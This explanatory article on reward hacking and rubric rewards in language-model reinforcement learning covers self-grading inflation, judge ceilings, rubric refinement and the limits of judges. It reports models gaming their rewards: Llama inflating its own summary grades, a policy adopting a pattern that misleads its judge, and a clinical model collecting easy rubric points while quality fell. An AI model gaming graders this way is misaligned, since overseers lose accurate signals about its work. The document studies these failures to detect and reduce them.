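When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward reached about 0.95, but the measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 without self-grading. Quality here is word overlap with a reference summary, not the share of summaries that were correct.

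Separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation but didn't remove it. Llama's grades exceeded the measured quality of its summaries by about 0.92 when the grades were the reward and by about 0.55 when they weren't, so more than half of the excess was ordinary overconfidence. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are clear, grades were almost never inflated without the incentive. Mistral overrated itself in arithmetic but still reached 75% accuracy, so inflating grades didn't always mean abandoning the task.

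### Telling a real ceiling from inflated scores

Suppose a policy that explains heat pumps gets full marks on almost every output. The developer can have a panel of stronger judges score outputs saved at several points in training. The panel shouldn't include the training judge, and its members should come from different developers so they are less likely to share blind spots. If the panel's scores rise along with the training judge's and level off near the maximum, the ceiling is probably real. If the panel's scores peak and then fall, the training scores are inflated. The direction of the panel's scores matters more than their distance from the training judge's, because the panel may be harsher. A sudden jump also deserves a closer look, because in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply as the policy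 adopted the misleading pattern.

Deleting content tests the training judge more directly. The developer takes outputs that received full marks, removes the explanation of why the pump works harder in the cold, and has the judge score them again. If the judge still gives credit for the explanation, its full marks are not evidence that an output contains one.

People should also read a random sample of the outputs that received full marks, because a lenient judge's mistakes are there. If they find no serious fault in $m$ outputs, the true share of faulty ones is probably below $3/m$, at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 100 puts the share below about 3%, provided that the readers notice the faults, which they often don't. When two annotators independently checked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. Together they found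 defects in 16, so the second annotator missed almost half. Having two people read each output, with the rubric beside them and the judge's score hidden, would catch more.

The developer can also hold some criteria out of training. If scores on the training criteria keep rising while scores on the held-out ones level off or fall, the policy is learning to satisfy particular items instead of writing better answers. The held-out criteria must test different things, since a reworded copy of a training criterion would rise with the original. The developer should also use a different judge to score them. Otherwise, a policy that has learned to win credit by claiming to be correct could do well on criteria it has never trained on.

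## Telling excellent outputs from good ones

If stronger judges and human readers confirm that most outputs deserve full marks, the developer needs a reward that can still separate the excellent ones from the good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that, for reinforcement learning, a reward's accuracy matters most in the high-reward tail, the small share of a model's possible outputs that are of the highest quality. Their theorem supports this claim for rewards that put the best outputs in the wrong order. A ceiling ties the best outputs, which has a different and milder effect.

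### How training reweights outputs

Developers usually want a policy to earn a high reward without moving far from the model it started as, so that it keeps the abilities it already has. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the average reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

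$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the dense heat-pump answer 90% of the time and the clear one 10% of the time, and their rewards are 0.7 and 0.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the share of clear answers rises to 45%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a weaker penalty, it rises to 86%. If both answers get the same reward, the share stays at 10% however weak the penalty is.

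### Why errors near the top cost most

Zhang and colleagues assume that the quality of the starting model's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An output of quality 0.7 is then better than 70% of them, and a policy's average quality is also its win rate against the starting model. They assume that the rewards have the same even spread, so the reward can put outputs in the wrong order but can't give many of them the same score. If $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the outputs that receive reward $u$, their Theorem 1 gives the trained policy's average quality as

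$$\bar{q}=\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

This is a weighted average of true quality, and the weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the reward. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the top tenth of rewards carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%, so reversing the order of the bottom half would barely change the average. The theorem also shows that errors in the reward don't change the KL divergence, so a faulty reward moves the policy as far as an accurate one but improves quality less.

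Zhang and colleagues calculated how several kinds of reward error affect the results. When the reward reverses the order of the best outputs, the win rate looks acceptable while the policy is close to its starting point, then collapses as the policy moves further away. A reward that ranks the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best possible result, even if it misgrades everything else.

The second finding, that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough, holds only if no bad outputs are ranked among them. The formula weights outputs by reward, not true quality, so the most harmful mistake is to give a bad output a top reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and the reward is accurate except that it puts 1% of outputs, with a quality of about 0.2, above all the others. The policy's average quality falls from 0.99 to 0.49. Reversing the order of the best 1% would lower it by only about 0.001.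 In Zhang and colleagues' calculated examples, the misgraded outputs always stay below the correctly ranked ones, but a judge that gives full marks for missing content can rank bad outputs among the best.

### A ceiling stalls progress, and misranking reverses it

The theorem doesn't cover ceilings, because a ceiling gives many outputs the same reward. The formula for the best policy still applies, though, and it shows what a ceiling does. Suppose the reward equals true quality up to 0.8 and stays at 0.8 for anything better. Training multiplies the probability of every output in the top fifth by the same amount, $e^{0.8/\beta}$. The multiplier for an output of lower quality $q$ is smaller by a factor of $e^{(0.8-q)/\beta}$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0. Strong optimisation therefore moves all the probability into the top fifth but leaves it evenly spread there, and the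 average of an even spread from 0.8 to 1 is 0.9. For any $\beta$, the average quality is

$$\bar{q}=\frac{0.18+0.8\beta-\beta^2(1-e^{-0.8/\beta})}{0.2+\beta(1-e^{-0.8/\beta})}$$

The table compares this reward with an accurate reward and one that reverses the order of the top fifth of outputs. Under the reversed reward, an output of quality 1 gets 0.8, and an output of quality just above 0.8 gets almost 1.

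| $\beta$ | Accurate reward | Reward capped at 0.8 | Top fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Under the cap, quality keeps rising but levels off at 0.9. Under the reversed reward, it peaks at about 0.85 and then falls, because the policy concentrates on the outputs that the reward wrongly ranks highest. The cap also limits the policy's KL divergence to $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. At that distance, training on an accurate reward would have given an average quality of 0.93, so most of the loss from a ceiling is the improvement that further training would have brought.

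If a share $s$ of the starting model's outputs reaches the cap, average quality stops rising at $1-s/2$. The loss is small when few outputs reach the cap. Han and colleagues recorded a saturation rate of 95.5%, and if that share of outputs reached the cap on every prompt, average quality would stop at 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the starting model.

Real rewards also depend on things other than quality, which the theorem leaves out by treating the reward as a function of quality alone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true quality $Q$ and a spurious part $S$, such as credit for a confident tone. Training then multiplies the probability of outputs of quality $Q$ by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and by an extra factor,

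$$m(Q)=\mathbb{E}\left[e^{S/\beta}\mid Q\right]$$

If spurious credit is equally common at every level of quality, $m$ is constant and average quality doesn't fall. But if worse outputs get spurious credit more often, training favours them.

A ceiling makes this problem much worse, because above the cap only the spurious part of the reward separates one output from another. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 and the reward wrongly adds 0.1 to outputs with a quality between 0.80 and 0.82. Without a cap, those outputs would make up about 1% of what the trained policy writes, because the best outputs still earn more. If the reward for quality stops rising at 0.8, they make up about 94%, and average quality is 0.82, compared with 0.89 under the same cap without the error. A ceiling alone is fairly harmless, but most judges make small errors, and a strongly optimised policy will find them.

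### Rubrics refined on strong outputs

A reward can't learn to separate excellent outputs from good ones without examples of excellent outputs, which the starting model rarely writes. In *RuACT* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered medical questions eight times each, and some rubric criteria went unmet in all eight answers. When the model was sampled 64 times, at least one answer met the criterion in only 21% of these cases.

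Developers can take strong outputs from better models instead, but a reward model trained on them may learn to recognise the better model's style. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such outputs to 5,000 from the policy, the resulting Bradley-Terry reward model guided the policy no better than one trained without them. Other teams have succeeded using up to 20 million samples. A rubric needs far fewer samples, and style doesn't affect its scores unless a criterion mentions it.

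Two strong outputs can meet the same yes-or-no criteria and tie, so Zhang and colleagues refine each rubric in rounds. In each round, they use the current rubric to score a pool of candidate outputs for one prompt and pick the top two. A language model then compares the pair and adds or revises criteria to capture what distinguishes the two outputs. The next round uses the revised rubric to pick a new pair.

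In one case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. A new criterion required the answer to say that the patient urgently needed a scan to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

The experiments used GRPO, a group-relative method, to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter base model. The health and general datasets each supplied 5,000 training prompts, and the finance dataset 1,147. GPT-4.1 wrote and refined the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini checked outputs against them. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a post-trained version of the same base model, which reasons before it answers.

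"Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse condition used 16 outputs per prompt from a wider set of strong models. Accuracy in the table is how often the rubric ranked two Qwen3-8B answers in the same order as GPT-4.1. HealthBench and PRBench are separate professional benchmarks with expert-written criteria.

| Rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
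|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Refined on four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

Accuracy stays below half because Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as a wrong answer. For example, a rubric that ties on 30% of pairs and orders 57.6% of the rest correctly has an accuracy of 40.3%. If new criteria halve the ties and the rubric still orders 57.6% of the untied pairs correctly, its accuracy rises to 49.0%. The whole improvement could therefore come from breaking ties, but the published figures don't separate ties from reversed orders. By the calculation above, a policy stops improving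 when the rubric ties outputs and gets worse when it reverses their order.

On pairs of weaker answers, which came from the untrained base model, the initial rubric was already 66.2% accurate, and the refined rubrics reached 66.7% to 69.8%. Refinement on great pairs therefore helped most among the stronger answers, which is the method's aim. Accuracy didn't perfectly match training results, since the diverse pairs gave lower accuracy than the other four great pairs but better policies. However, the accuracy difference was only 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts, which could easily be chance.

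Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the cleanest test of whether strong examples matter, because nothing else changes. Using the great pair raised the win rate by about 4 points in health and about 3 in finance. Four rounds of refinement produced larger gains, but no condition used four good pairs, so the effect of stronger outputs can't be separated from the effect of extra rounds. In health, training on the initial rubric was no better than training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, which gave a win rate of 25.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.300.

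GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose to use one model for both so that differences between two judges' preferences wouldn't confound the comparison. Because of this choice, the benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement than the win rates. On the benchmarks, the gains from the initial to the best rubric were smaller but consistent, at about 0.05 in health and 0.03 in finance.

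In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubric or on one refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the diverse rubrics also declined, but much later.

### Other explanations for the decline

The 2026 work on rubrics bears only indirectly on the claim about the high-reward tail. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) supports part of that claim. Its method also uses pairs of outputs to improve rubrics, and its policies did best among those compared on three general benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 was again the judge, and the experiment didn't test whether the gains came from the best outputs.

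*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a competing explanation for why training on rubrics goes wrong. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on clinical cases with rubric rewards, its score on the consensus part of HealthBench fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes the drop to criteria that are easy to meet. If a rubric adds up its criteria, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can raise the reward only as much as a reminder to drink water. The model can already write the reminder, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that it often gets wrong, so the reminder is the easier way to raise the reward.

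The researchers checked this without any training by altering the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward, but naming only the general topic didn't. Recommending an unjustified high-risk test didn't lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar gap in the rubrics they studied. In the 12,956 criteria they classified for 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% to criteria that reward it for avoiding something. Training raised the share of "contain" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and included more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused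 the decline.

This explanation is compatible with the theorem, which shows that errors at the top of the reward scale are the harmful ones, because an answer that collects many easy points rises to the top even if its true quality is mediocre. But it suggests a different remedy, in which a developer probably needs weak outputs that score well as much as strong outputs. Comparing two excellent answers may never reveal that the rubric scores a bad one too highly, because neither contains the fault. *Chasing the Tail* provides some evidence of this in health, where good pairs accounted for 56.5% of the refinements that introduced penalties or prohibitions, and great pairs for 43.5%. Great pairs more often led to splitting a complex criterion into parts.

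### Rubrics that change with the policy

A refined rubric can reach its ceiling too. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) keeps updating the rubric while the policy trains, yet in about 75% of groups every output still scored at least 0.8. When all the outputs in a group got the same score, it was almost always because they all met the criteria.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has one model both solve problems and write the criteria for judging its reasoning. It rewards the writing of criteria with

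$$r=\frac{K_{\text{valid}}}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria and $K_{\text{valid}}$ is the number that pass two tests. Some outputs must meet the criterion while others don't, and meeting it must go along with reaching the correct final answer. The requirement of a correct answer stops the model from inventing arbitrary distinctions, but it limits the method to problems whose answers the developer can check. An explanation of a heat pump has no such final answer.

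*RuACT* replaces a criterion that every output meets with several finer ones, keeping its total weight in the reward the same. A separate judge, which was not given the yes-or-no verdicts, found differences in quality among outputs that had all passed. The researchers chose the finer criteria on one batch of outputs and tested them on another, where the average contrast between rewards rose from 0.053 to 0.365. The ceiling had therefore hidden differences that a model could detect. But greater contrast doesn't necessarily mean more accurate rewards, and the judge was a language model, so the result doesn't show that experts would rank the outputs the same way.

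### Can judges recognise excellent work?

All of these methods assume that some rater can tell which of two strong outputs is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* using AI safety research proposals, which have no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, with several rounds of selection to keep the best. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, where 1 meant typical language model output and 5 meant work comparable to a full-time safety researcher's.

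Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and was strongly confident in both scores. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, favored it 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the typical error from chance is about 5 points, so 60% is only narrowly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any of the other models from chance.

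A Bradley-Terry reward model that fitted 60% agreement exactly would give the better proposal an advantage of $\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or 0.41. At 77% agreement, the advantage would be 1.21, about three times as large. Some of the judging model's errors were systematic, so collecting more of its judgements wouldn't remove them. On pairs of proposals for the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

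A finer scale didn't solve the problem. When Fable 5 scored proposals one at a time, from 1 to 5 with two decimal places, the choices implied by its scores were 58% accurate, close to its result for direct comparison. More reasoning helped more than the finer scale did, raising its accuracy on direct comparisons from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. Another model, Kimi K3, reached 66% when given examples of the researchers' scores, but models given such examples often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

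In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that neither side had a fair chance to show its ability. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote out little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

The human scores are a weak standard. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, counting judgements at every level of confidence. After discussion, agreement on strongly confident judgements was 68%. The benchmark's 77% applies to pairs that one expert placed at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so agreement about smaller differences is probably lower.

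Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which careful checking can correct. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. More annotators or a finer scale would measure the latter two kinds of disagreement more precisely but would not resolve them, so a developer has to decide whose idea of excellence the reward should follow.
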